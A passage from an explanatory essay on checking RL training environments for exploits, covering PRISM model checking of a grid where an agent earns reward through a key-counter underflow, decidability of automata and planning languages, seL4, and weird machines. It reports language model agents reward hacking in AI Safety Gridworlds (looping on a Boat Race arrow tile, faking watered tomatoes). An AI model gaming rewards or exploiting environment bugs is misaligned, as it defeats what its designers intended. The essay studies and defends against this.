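This progress greatly reduces the effort of verification and may help people write world models, but it doesn't show that a world model is true. The newsletter's author calls the remaining difficulty the "world-spec gap" and gives the example of side-channel attacks, in which an attacker learns a secret from physical signals such as a computer's power consumption or radio emissions. A provably correct program can still leak a password through radio emissions because its specification doesn't cover them.

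### What designers can restrict

Designers cannot replace physics with a weaker language, but they can restrict the model they use in a proof and the agent's means of sensing and affecting the world. If the agent has fewer ways to act, the proof needs a less detailed model.

Digital electronics is the most successful example. The transistors on a chip are analogue devices, but conventional design drives them so hard that each output quickly settles at high or low, which lets engineers reason about logic instead of voltages. Layzell's transistors were not restricted in this way, and neither was an earlier circuit that Bird and Layzell describe, which Adrian Thompson evolved on a corner of a digital chip. It distinguished a 1 kHz signal from a 10 kHz one without a clock, apparently by using tiny delays that depended on the analogue properties of the silicon. Ordinary design rules make circuits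 easier to verify, but they would have ruled this one out because they forbid the loops it used.

Even digital logic only approximates the physics underneath. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by interfering with the physical behaviour of the hardware. They therefore want proofs to extend down to the sensors, memory and actuators (the parts through which a machine acts). Their examples include chips that work only in a permitted location and devices that erase their secret keys if tampered with.

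The simplest restriction on a robot may be a speed limit. Suppose a warehouse robot's motors cannot drive it faster than 2 metres per second, whatever its controller commands, and it has the same reaction time and brakes as the car. On a floor with friction of 0.4, it stops within 1.6 metres. If spilled oil lowers the friction to 0.1, it still stops within 3.1 metres. A warehouse has room to leave 3.1 metres everywhere, so its engineers can include oil in their model from the start, whereas the engineers of the faster car could not practically include ice.

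## Languages in which a whole environment can be checked

The designers of a simulated warehouse write its physics themselves, so they could apply the rule of least power to the environment as well as the reward, and write both in a language whose programs a computer can analyse completely. Suitable languages have existed for decades, although researchers developed most of them to verify protocols, controllers and plans rather than to train agents. These languages differ mainly in how they handle time and quantities, and small differences there determine whether a checker can always produce an answer.

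### Finite models

PRISM is a tool for checking models that involve chance. In the language that the PRISM manual describes, a model consists of modules, and each module has variables and commands. A variable is either true-or-false or a whole number within a fixed range. A command has a guard, which is the condition for using it, and one or more updates with probabilities. In the manual's first example, two processes share a resource, and one of the commands is:

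```
[] x=1 & y!=2 -> (x'=2);
```

Here x is the state of one process, y is the state of the other, and a prime marks a new value. A process in state 2 is using the resource, so this command lets the first process go from state 1 to state 2 only while the other is not in state 2. Two more commands give the first process a 20% chance of moving from state 0 to state 1 at each step, and make it equally likely to stay in state 2 or go back to 0. The other process follows the same commands with x and y exchanged. A search from the starting point (0, 0) reaches every one of the nine combinations of x and y except (2, 2), which proves that the two processes never use the resource at the same time.

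A PRISM model can also contain labels and rewards, so designers could put the environment, the labelling function and the reward in one file. Because the number of states is finite, every question about which states an agent can reach is decidable. PRISM combines exhaustive search with numerical methods, so it can calculate probabilities and expected rewards. It accepts unbounded integers only for a few kinds of analysis, mostly simulation, or when the model still has finitely many states.

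### The key and the exit, with the grid included

In a slightly simplified version of the key-and-exit grid, a dropped key returns to its starting cell. The robot can be in any of 100 cells, the key is either in its starting cell or with the robot, and the counter has 256 values, so there are 100 × 2 × 256 = 51,200 environment states. The checker also has to track the reward machine's three states and one bit that records whether the robot has ever picked up the key, which makes 51,200 × 3 × 2 = 307,200 combinations.

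The extra bit lets the checker ask a question that the check on the reward machine could not, which is whether the robot ever earns the point without having picked up the key. In PRISM's language, the faulty code for "drop" looks like this:

```
[drop] true -> (keys'=mod(keys+255,256)) & (held'=false);
```

Adding 255 and keeping the remainder after division by 256 has the same effect as subtracting one from a byte, so 0 becomes 255. The checker starts with the robot at (0, 0) and tries all six actions, then all six from each new state, and so on. At the tenth step it finds the underflow exploit:

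| Step | Action | Cell | Counter | Reward machine | Ever picked up? | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | (0, 0) | 0 | u₀ | No | |
| 1 | Drop | (0, 0) | 255 | u₁ | No | 0 |
| 2 to 9 | Move towards exit | (0, 1) to (0, 8) | 255 | u₁ | No | 0 |
| 10 | Move towards exit | (0, 9) | 255 | u₂ | No | 1 |

The search needs no training and no guess about what might be wrong. Within nine steps the robot can reach only 220 states, so the checker finds the exploit after examining less than 0.1% of the combinations. It also proves that no shorter exploit exists.

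Suppose the designers now change the guard from "true" to "keys>0" and subtract one as usual. The robot can then reach just 498 combinations: 100 before it picks up the key, 198 between then and the exit, and 200 after it has earned its point, if it keeps walking. In none of them does a rewarded step come before the key. With the bug, the robot could reach 152,933, because every drop with empty hands produced a new counter value. (PRISM evaluates guards on the state before a step, so a reward machine written as a PRISM module would read its labels one step late. These counts are for a search that updates everything together.)

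The grid is tiny by the standards of such tools. According to PRISM's answers to common questions, the default method can normally handle 10⁷ to 10⁸ states on a typical PC, and another method has managed 10¹⁰ or 10¹¹ in some case studies. But each additional byte in the environment multiplies the number of combinations by 256:

| Bytes added to the grid | Combinations |
|---|---|
| 0 | 307,200 |
| 1 | About 79 million |
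| 2 | About 20 billion |
| 3 | About 5 trillion |

Verification researchers call this state explosion. Checking may take less time and memory than the number of combinations suggests, since the robot may reach few of them and PRISM stores large sets of similar states compactly. But PRISM's developers call its performance unpredictable and warn that a seemingly simple model can exhaust a computer's memory. Even an Atari console with 128 bytes of RAM has 2^1024 possible memory states.

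### Adding clocks

A finite model has to divide time into ticks, which limits how accurately it can describe a physical process. *A theory of timed automata* (Alur and Dill, 1994) avoids this by giving a finite-state machine a set of real-valued clocks that all run at the same speed. A transition can reset some of the clocks to zero, and its guard can compare them with constants. To describe a warehouse door that closes between 3 and 5 seconds after it opens, a designer resets a clock x when the door opens and puts the guard 3 ≤ x ≤ 5 on the transition that closes it.

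Clock readings are real numbers, so there are infinitely many states, but Alur and Dill showed that a checker needs to distinguish only finitely many groups of them, called regions. Two sets of readings are in the same region if they agree on the whole-number part of each clock, which clocks are exactly at a whole number, and the order of the fractional parts. The whole-number parts determine which guards hold, and the order of the fractions determines which clock will reach its next whole number first. Once a clock has passed the largest constant in its guards, its exact reading no longer matters.

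One of their examples has two clocks, with 2 and 1 as the largest constants. It has 28 regions. In general, n clocks with largest constants c₁, …, cₙ have at most

n! × 2ⁿ × (2c₁ + 2) × … × (2cₙ + 2)

regions. For the example this bound is 192, but for ten clocks with constants up to 10 it is about 10²³. Alur and Dill's algorithm avoids storing all the regions at once, so it needs an amount of memory that grows only polynomially with the length of the description. Computer scientists call this class of problems PSPACE. The running time can still be exponential.

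The property automaton has to be deterministic, meaning that it never has a choice of next state, because no algorithm can decide in general whether every behaviour of one timed automaton is also a behaviour of another that is not deterministic. The reward machines and property automata in the key-and-exit check meet this requirement. *PRISM 4.0* combines clocks with random choices.

### Quantities that change at different rates

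Hybrid automata let a real-valued quantity change over time according to different rules in different states of the automaton, so they can describe a water tank or a battery, which clocks alone cannot. In *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?*, Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues (1998) looked for the most general kind of hybrid automaton that an algorithm can still check.

They focused on rectangular automata, where each quantity changes at a rate within a fixed interval. In their example, a valve makes the water level in a tank either fall at 2 to 4 centimetres per second or rise at 1 to 3. If the level starts at 10 centimetres and falls for two seconds, it ends between 2 and 6. If it then rises for three seconds, it ends between 5 and 15. As with the range of friction for the braking car, the model allows every behaviour within the limits, and a checker only needs to track the limits.

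Henzinger and colleagues proved that reachability is decidable, again in PSPACE, if the automaton never compares two quantities that change at different rates, and if it resets a quantity to a value from a fixed interval whenever that quantity's range of rates changes. The tank can break the second condition, because turning a valve does not reset the water level. A designer can avoid this if the valve always turns at a fixed level, say 10 centimetres, because the automaton can then reset the level to 10 without changing it.

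Without the rule about resets, adding one stopwatch (a clock that the automaton can pause) to a system that has only clocks makes reachability undecidable. A meter that records how long a robot's motor has run is a stopwatch, so ordinary machines easily fall outside the decidable class. The proof builds a two-counter machine and, like the pinball table, relies on exact real numbers.

In *Symbolic Model Checking for Rectangular Hybrid Systems*, Henzinger and Majumdar point out that rectangular dynamics can approximate more complicated dynamics as closely as one likes. A closer approximation requires a larger model. In a physics engine, the force between two touching objects depends on both of their positions, whereas in a rectangular automaton each quantity changes independently within its limits. A designer would have to divide the positions into many small boxes, or accept wide limits and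 the false alarms they cause.

### Planning languages and two counters

Planning languages describe an environment as a set of facts and actions. Each action has preconditions that must hold before the agent can use it, and effects that change the facts. "Pick up", for instance, requires the robot to be in the key's cell and makes it true that the robot has the key. If there are only finitely many facts, an algorithm can decide whether some sequence of actions reaches a goal. According to Rintanen's *Complexity of Concurrent Temporal Planning*, the basic problem is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem solvable with polynomial memory. If actions take time and can overlap, the general problem may need exponential memory.

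Adding unlimited numbers brings undecidability back. Malte Helmert proved this in 2002, even for languages that can only add constants to numbers and compare them with zero. Helal and Lakemeyer (2025), in *Simple Numeric Planning with Two Variables is Decidable*, explain that the proof turns a program for a two-counter machine into a planning problem. Two numbers, x and y, hold the counters, and a finite set of facts records the current line of the program. Suppose line 4 is "if x is zero, go to line 9; otherwise subtract one from x and go to line 5". It becomes two actions:

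- If the line is 4 and x = 0, set the line to 9.
- If the line is 4 and x > 0, subtract one from x and set the line to 5.

Only one action is ever available, so the agent can do nothing but run the program. It can reach the goal "the line is the halt instruction" only if the program halts. A planner that always gave the right answer would therefore solve the halting problem.

Gnad, Helmert and colleagues (2023), in *Planning over Integers*, found that two unlimited numbers and a single variable with finitely many values are enough to make planning undecidable. They write that this surprised them. One of their constructions repeatedly applies the rule from Lothar Collatz's conjecture: halve n if it is even, and replace it with 3n + 1 if it is odd. A number x starts at n, and the actions subtract 2 from it as often as possible, counting the subtractions in a second number, b. If n is 3, this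 leaves x = 1 and b = 1, and the remainder of 1 shows that n is odd. The next actions raise x to 3, add 6 for each unit of b, and add 1, which gives 10, as the rule requires. John Conway had already proved that some rules of this kind are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can tell which starting numbers eventually reach 1.

A small restriction can make the problem decidable. Helal and Lakemeyer proved that it is decidable with two unlimited numbers and no other variables, because the agent then has nowhere to store the current program line.

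In the key-and-exit grid, the designers could replace the byte with an unlimited integer and checking would remain decidable, since a single counter is a simple kind of stack. If the language also allowed an unlimited count of coins, no algorithm could check every grid written in it, though the checker might still succeed on most of them. Limiting the numbers also restores decidability, as *On the Compilability of Bounded Numeric Planning* notes with credit to Helmert, but large limits bring back state explosion.

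### Game description languages

Researchers who test game-playing agents have their own small languages for describing environments. Schaul's *A Video Game Description Language for Model-based or Interactive Learning* introduced one of them, VGDL, for two-dimensional games. It lets people design a game quickly without writing loops or other control structures. Perez-Liebana's *VGDL and the GVGAI Framework* counts 200 VGDL games.

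A complete VGDL game can fit into about a dozen lines. *Compiling VGDL into Causal Models* (Jiwatode, Rosenhahn and Dockhorn, 2026) gives an example with four kinds of object: a player, walls, a goal and an enemy that moves at random. Three rules describe collisions. The player steps back after hitting a wall, a goal disappears when the player touches it, and the player dies when touching an enemy. Two more rules end the game, with a win when no goals remain or a loss when no player remains. A map made of letters shows where everything starts.

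The descriptions are restricted, but they call general code. The rule for walls is just the name "stepBack", and the enemy's behaviour is just "RandomNPC". A library of ready-made concepts defines these names. According to pygame's *A video game description language (VGDL)* (2012), programmers extend the language by writing new modules for this library. Others have since extended the language, and *Ludii as a Competition Platform* (2019) mentions a rudimentary physics engine added in 2017. A checker that reads only the game file could establish that the game applies "stepBack" when a player hits a wall, but not that the player can never end up inside the wall.

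*Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) describes the game description languages of its time as not Turing-complete, but it places no limit on the complexity of the interpreter that turns a description into a game. It suggests that an interpreter could include a complete commercial engine such as Unity. A language with such an interpreter can make games shorter to describe and easier to generate without making them easier to verify.

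Logic-based languages such as Stanford's GDL come closer to what a checker needs, because the rules themselves define how the game changes. They suit board games better than arcade games.

Jiwatode and colleagues show how to make some of the hidden code visible. Their method translates each part of a VGDL game into equations for the next moment's positions, collisions and outcomes. They claim "absolute causal fidelity" to the game's mechanics, but note that errors will arise if the implementation deviates from the VGDL design, for example because of bugs. Environment exploits use such bugs.

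### When the model is not the program

The key-and-exit check can have the same gap. The PRISM command for "drop" reproduced the underflow because whoever wrote it knew that the counter was a byte. A designer who thinks in terms of keys would more naturally write "keys−1", which would not reproduce the underflow.

PRISM reports an error instead of wrapping such numbers round, as it did in a case that Anuroop (2015) brought to its mailing list, where an update could produce −1 for a variable that did not allow it. Another member, Marcin Copik, replied that this was probably a mistake in the model. A designer who got the same error in the grid might check the simulator's code and find the bug, but might just as naturally add "keys>0" to the model and leave the simulator alone. The checker would then explore the 498 combinations and prove that the robot always picks up the key first, even though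 the robot trained in the simulator would learn to drop a key it didn't have.

Some tools make this more likely by ignoring every case in which a number overflows. Ignoring these cases is usually sensible, because overflows tend to be artefacts of the small number ranges in a model.

Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker mention that tools can extract models from C, C++ or Java source code, so designers do not have to write them by hand. The tools use abstract interpretation, which replaces exact values with broader descriptions of them. An extracted model can preserve a bug like the underflow if the tool treats the byte as a byte, but descriptions that are too broad cause false alarms again.

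The most direct remedy is to train the agent in the checked model itself, so that no separate simulator can differ from it. This is practical for a grid, but it doesn't help a laboratory that wants its agents to use a real web browser or play a commercial game. Training could also be too slow, because it can take hundreds of millions of episodes, as it did in hide-and-seek, and a program designed to search a model exhaustively may run each episode slowly. A compiler could turn the model into fast code, but then the guarantee would depend on the compiler being correct.

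Every repair to the environment also requires another check, so a check that took a day would be a serious burden in a run like *Avalon-M1*'s, where developers made hundreds of fixes during training.

### Learned models that a checker can analyse

Writing a checkable model of a complicated environment takes skilled work, and several research groups hope that AI can do it. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) has a language model write the rules of a declared world as a program and accepts the program only if it reproduces those rules exactly. The agent can then plan and act using the same program. This removes the errors that build up when a neural network predicts one step after another, as in the learned version of Doom. The paper also reports that a language model trained on many such worlds did better in worlds it had not seen.

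Any remaining error lies in the specification or in perception, the step from raw observations to the symbols that the program uses. If somebody declares that dropping subtracts one from a byte, a program that reproduces the declaration exactly will contain the exploit, and a search could then find it, as in the grid. An error in perception is an unsound label.

*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) has the more ambitious aim of letting agents build checkable models of unfamiliar environments as they go. A language model would watch the agent explore and write a PRISM program that describes what it has seen. A checker would test the program against a specification and return any counterexamples, and the language model would revise the program. The paper appeared in a conference track for new ideas and contains no experiments. It lists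 obstacles, including programs that contradict themselves, slow verification, and errors that grow as the model or the specification drifts.

Delgrange cites earlier work, some of it his own, in which agents learned simplified models along with a measure of how much these differ from the real environment. With such a measure, a proof about the model can give an approximate guarantee about the environment. But current estimates of the error are conservative, and they often assume that the agent has already explored every state or that the data come from a fixed source, which is false whenever the policy changes during training.

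In one of Delgrange's examples, a delivery robot has learned a model of a warehouse mostly from its main corridor, and then discovers a shortcut that seems likely to earn a high reward. The model predicts that the shortcut is safe only because the robot has never been there when forklifts were passing. Delgrange wants the checker to mark such a route as uncertified until the robot has collected more data. This requires an error estimate that is larger in places the robot has rarely visited.

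## Whether the power of the language is the right thing to restrict

Writing an environment in a weak language makes it easier to check but doesn't make it safe. Language models have gamed rewards in grids small enough for a computer to search completely, while engineers have proved that a much larger program in C meets its specification. The exploits available to an agent seem to depend less on the language than on what the agent's actions can make the environment do. Security researchers have worked out this idea in some detail.

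### Gaming rewards in small grids

The AI Safety Gridworlds are nine small puzzles that Jan Leike and colleagues published in 2017. An agent moves around a grid and earns a reward, while a hidden score records how well it did what the designers wanted. The designers deliberately made the reward differ from the hidden score in five of the puzzles and made the two identical in the other four.

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave these puzzles to language models. The prompt showed the grid as text characters and listed the possible moves, but did not explain the goal. Four models each played 100 episodes of up to 50 steps on every puzzle. The researchers then trained four smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on four of the puzzles using the visible reward.

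In the Boat Race puzzle, the designers want the agent to complete laps of a track, but the agent earns reward for entering arrow tiles in the right direction. In one episode, GPT-5-mini spent the last 14 steps moving on and off one arrow tile, even though its written reasoning referred to this back-and-forth movement. All four smaller models learned the same loop in training. Completing perfect laps would give a hidden score of about 50.

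| Model | Average reward | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 9.43 | 12.66 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which completed laps | 24.07 | 48.42 |
| Qwen2.5 with 7 and 14 billion parameters, after training | About 22 | About 0 |

Çağatan and Zhao blame a lack of exploration. The models found the loop at once, and training reinforced it before they had completed a lap. Prompts that encouraged exploration, a longer record of past moves and finer-grained credit for individual steps didn't help in the puzzles where the researchers tried them. The similar rewards in the table may be another reason. Near-perfect laps earned 24 points and the loop about 22, so even a model that had tried both would have had little incentive to prefer laps.

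The loop comes from a fault in the reward. It isn't an environment exploit, because every move has the effect that the designers intended. A check on the reward alone could find the fault. If each arrow tile had its own label, which was true when the agent entered the tile in the right direction, a designer could check whether the same tile can ever give reward twice in a row. The search would return a three-step trace in which the agent moves onto the tile, off it, and onto it again. A reward machine with one state per arrow tile, which rewards the agent only for entering the next tile along the track, would remove the loop.

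Another puzzle, Tomato Watering, is closer to an environment exploit. The agent earns reward for tomatoes that look watered, and it can use a bucket to make them all look that way. GPT-5-mini averaged 13.26 in reward but only 3.41 on the hidden score, which suggests that it used the trick. A check on the reward could not reveal this, because the label for a watered tomato becomes true without any water. The underflow in the key-and-exit grid is the same kind of fault, in an environment with only 51,200 states. Neither grid can run arbitrary programs, so a weak language evidently doesn't prevent environment exploits. It does let a checker find them, as long as someone specifies the intended outcome, such as a tomato that has actually been watered.

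The hidden scores should be interpreted with care because the models had to guess the goal. When the researchers told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps, its hidden score in Boat Race rose from −9.06 to 21.96. In a puzzle that tests whether agents avoid being switched off, Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored very well, but only because it mistook the shutdown tile for an object to collect.

### A correct program in a powerful language

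seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that has unlimited access to the hardware. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, proved that its 8,700 lines of C always behave as their specification requires. Rice's theorem rules out an algorithm that could do this for every C program, but it doesn't stop people from doing it for one.

They defined which states of the C code correspond to which states of a more abstract description of the kernel, then proved that every step the code can take preserves this correspondence. In the key-and-exit grid, the correspondence would be that the counter equals the number of keys the robot holds, which the faulty code for "drop" violates.

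Programs running on seL4 are in the same position as an agent in a training environment. The proof holds however they change the things they have access to, so it covers malicious programs as well as faulty ones. An environment with a proof like this would follow its specification whatever the agent did.

The proof took about 20 person-years, 11 of them on seL4 itself. Before it began in earnest, student projects and an adaptation to a second type of processor had uncovered 16 defects in the code. The verification uncovered another 144. When one new feature changed less than 5% of the code, verifying the kernel again took about a person-year. At that rate, developers could not verify hundreds of environment fixes in the middle of a training run.

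Klein and colleagues restricted the language, but not its computing power. They gave up features such as "goto" statements, pointers to local variables and calls through function pointers, because these make proofs harder. The remaining subset has loops, arithmetic and memory, so it can compute whatever C can. They also kept interrupts off for most of the time the kernel is running, so they did not have to consider a possible interruption at every line. seL4 is therefore good evidence that a program in a powerful language can be correct, but not that programmers can achieve this without restricting how they write it.

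The guarantee also depends on assumptions listed in seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, including the correctness of the hardware, a few hundred lines of assembly code and about 1,200 lines of startup code. The seL4 project warns that users may expect behaviour that no proved property covers. Each type of processor also needs further work. Proofcraft (2026), a company that maintains the proofs, announced in August that it had proved confidentiality for 64-bit Arm processors, meaning that programs on the kernel cannot learn information without permission. That proof doesn't cover leaks through timing.

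Environment exploits can therefore occur without a powerful language, and a powerful language doesn't make them inevitable.

### The agent's actions as a program

The concept of a weird machine, from security research, explains this better. *Exploit Programming* (Bratus, Locasto and colleagues, 2011) describes a weird machine as an unintended computer inside a piece of software, which an attacker programs by sending it carefully chosen inputs. One example is printf, the C function that prints text according to a template. A little-known code in the template makes printf write the number of characters printed so far to a memory address. An attacker who can supply the template can therefore change the program's memory, although the programmer only meant to print something. Each such operation works as an instruction, and attackers can combine many of them. Bratus and colleagues regard an exploit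 as a proof that an unforeseen computation is possible, and so as the counterpart of a correctness proof like seL4's.

Dullien makes the idea precise in *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability*. The programmer intends a machine with a finite set of states and rules for moving between them. Some states of the real program correspond to states of the intended machine, and others occur briefly on the way from one to the next. All the rest are weird states. In a weird state, the program still runs its ordinary code in response to inputs, but on data the code was never meant to handle. The weird machine is the resulting computer, and for whoever controls the inputs, "sending input is the same thing as programming".

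An agent's actions are inputs in this sense. In the key-and-exit grid, a count of 255 for a robot with no key is a weird state. The robot enters it by choosing "drop", and its nine moves to the exit are the program. This example involves no Turing-complete machine. Dullien criticises the common practice of demonstrating an exploit by showing that it allows arbitrary computation. He requires only that an exploit break a security property.

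Dullien's main example is a server that stores up to 5,000 passwords, each with a secret. Anyone who sends a stored password receives its secret, and the server then deletes the pair. Nobody should be able to obtain a secret more easily than by guessing a 32-bit password. Dullien wrote two versions of the server for the same simple processor. One keeps the pairs in a plain array, and the other uses linked lists, where each record also holds the address of the next. The attacker may pause the program once and flip one bit of its memory, outside a few protected cells.

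An attacker can break the linked-list version by changing one bit. The attacker stores some pairs next to the victim's, then changes a bit in one of the addresses so that the server reads the next record one cell too late. The server then treats one of the attacker's secrets as a password, which lets the attacker request and delete the misread record. Deleting it overwrites the victim's password with an address. The attacker knows that address, sends it as the password and receives the victim's secret.

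Dullien proves that an attacker who changes a bit in the array version gains no more than they would from sending about 10,000 extra messages. This is a very small advantage, since there are more than four billion possible passwords. The two programs use the same instructions to do the same job, and differ only in what an attacker's inputs can do once something has gone wrong.

In *Weird Machines as Insecure Compilation* (2019), Paykin, Mertens and colleagues object that the intended machine exists only in the programmer's head. They instead define a weird machine as behaviour that the compiled program can produce but its source code can't. This definition is more exact, but it suits training environments less well, because somebody still has to say what an environment was intended to do. If a programmer stores the key count in an unsigned byte in C, the rules of C turn 0 minus 1 into 255.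 The source code then allows everything the compiled grid does, so there is no exploit on this definition. There is one on Dullien's definition, because the designers never meant a robot without a key to count as having 255.

That can be difficult. Whether box surfing involved a weird state depends on what the hide-and-seek designers meant their physics to allow, and they may never have decided this in detail. The Boat Race loop involves no weird state, so the concept covers environment exploits but not badly chosen rewards.

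If the danger lies in what inputs can trigger, designers can limit that directly. Dullien prefers defences that detect a large class of weird states and quickly stop the program over ones that block a particular trick. In the grid, a single line could end the episode without reward whenever the count exceeds the number of keys that exist. This would stop the exploit at its first step even if nobody had thought of an agent dropping a key it didn't have. The penalty for hiders who went near the outer walls blocked only one trick, and the hiders eventually boxed in the seekers without going near the walls.

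Dullien also doubts that randomness gives lasting protection against someone who attacks the same target repeatedly, as an agent does in training. The learned version of Doom is a partial counterexample, because extra randomness made exploits there less reliable and led to better play in the real game.

### Finding faults and repairing them

A more familiar remedy is to leave the language as it is, and find and repair faults. Learning agents can help find them. Bergdahl, Gordillo and colleagues (2021), in *Augmenting Automated Game Testing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tried this at the games company Electronic Arts. In one test level, players could walk through a wall because it had no collision data. A scripted agent that followed the level's map of walkable routes never found this fault, but an agent rewarded for approaching its goals soon learned to walk through the wall as a shortcut.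 In another level, the places where learning agents ran out of time revealed all five spots where a player could get stuck. The agents made about 30,000 moves a second, roughly as many as 3,000 human players.

The researchers built these small levels with the faults in them, so the results don't show how many unknown faults such agents would find in a finished game. Early in training the agents spread out across the whole level, but fully trained agents kept to the shortcut. An agent that has found one exploit may stop visiting the places where it would have found others, so developers need to repair the first fault and train again.

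Language models have since become very good at finding security faults. According to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), they found under 20% of the vulnerabilities in one benchmark at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026. In six months, Anthropic's own models found more than 29,000 possible vulnerabilities in important software projects, but people had been able to review only about 6,000.

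Environment exploits are harder to detect, because a simulator usually keeps running when an agent uses an exploit. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) studies this type of fault. A logic bug breaks an implicit rule about how the software should work but rarely causes the kind of failure that automated tools notice. The paper compares four ways of finding logic bugs with language models, and the simplest worked best.

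Even a good search that finds no faults doesn't prove that there are none. Suppose a grid has a fault that appears only if an episode begins with one particular sequence of ten actions. With six possible actions, there are 6¹⁰ (about 60 million) such sequences, so a million episodes of random play would have about a 98% chance of missing the fault. A million clean episodes show that the fault is rare under random play, but training changes how the agent plays and could make that sequence common. Testing can rule the fault out only if it covers every state the agent can reach, which amounts to a proof.

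Repairs can still help a lot. In one set of coding tasks, hardening removed nearly nine-tenths of the exploits. Security researchers are less hopeful about stopping an attacker who keeps trying. Communications of the ACM's *Research Highlights* describes exploitability as endemic to the software under attack, not just the result of a programmer's mistake. It argues that no set of separate countermeasures will be enough without a theory of how the software's layers interact.

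Proof has meanwhile become a more realistic alternative, because AI can now write most of it. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives the scope. For inputs under 64 megabytes, and in a model of a particular processor and operating system, the programs finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. (An assertion is a condition that the programmer writes into the code and that should always be true there.)

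A proof that the key-and-exit grid never crashes would not rule out the underflow, because the underflow doesn't cause a crash. But a designer could add an assertion to the code that the counter matches the keys, and a proof that the assertion never fails would rule out the exploit. The proof of memory safety would also rule out stray writes to the counter.

AI agents have also verified much larger systems. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* describes a proof of 1.6 million lines for xv6, a small teaching operating system, on which many Claude agents worked in parallel. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to prove security properties of the code library behind the Signal messaging app. Those proofs run to about 6.5 million lines and rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor rules. A computer can check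 the proofs, but people have to judge whether the specifications and rules are correct.

### Three answers compared

One possible answer is that a restricted reward achieves little unless designers restrict the environment too. Sassaman and colleagues take this position on software that reads hostile input, so applying it to training environments is an extrapolation. The best argument for restricting both is that a checker can search a finite model completely, as it did when it found the ten-step exploit in the grid. The main objection is that nobody can write a real web browser or a warehouse in a restricted language, so an agent trained in a checked environment will eventually have to act in an unchecked one.

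A more modest answer is that a restricted reward is worth having by itself. The check takes little computation, its result holds in every environment, and it can catch mistakes like the Boat Race loop. It may also give false confidence, because a reward function can pass the check and still reward box surfing or a proof that Lean never checked. Toro Icarte and colleagues wanted reward machines to speed up learning, while the robot-arm results of Li, Klassen and colleagues come closer to a safety argument. The full case for restricted rewards depends on sound labels and combines results from several fields, and it does not seem to have been published as a whole.

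The third possibility is that designers should prove or enforce particular facts about what the agent's actions can do, instead of limiting computing power. seL4 and Dullien's two servers are the best evidence for this, and AI has made such proofs much easier to produce. But every proof needs a specification. Kernel developers can write down what each request to the kernel should do, but few designers could list everything that a physics engine ought to allow. A reward machine eases this difficulty, because its designers can start by specifying only when its few labels should be true. Dullien has published a similar case for ordinary software, and Melo and colleagues have published one for AI models. Applying these arguments to training environments is again an extrapolation.
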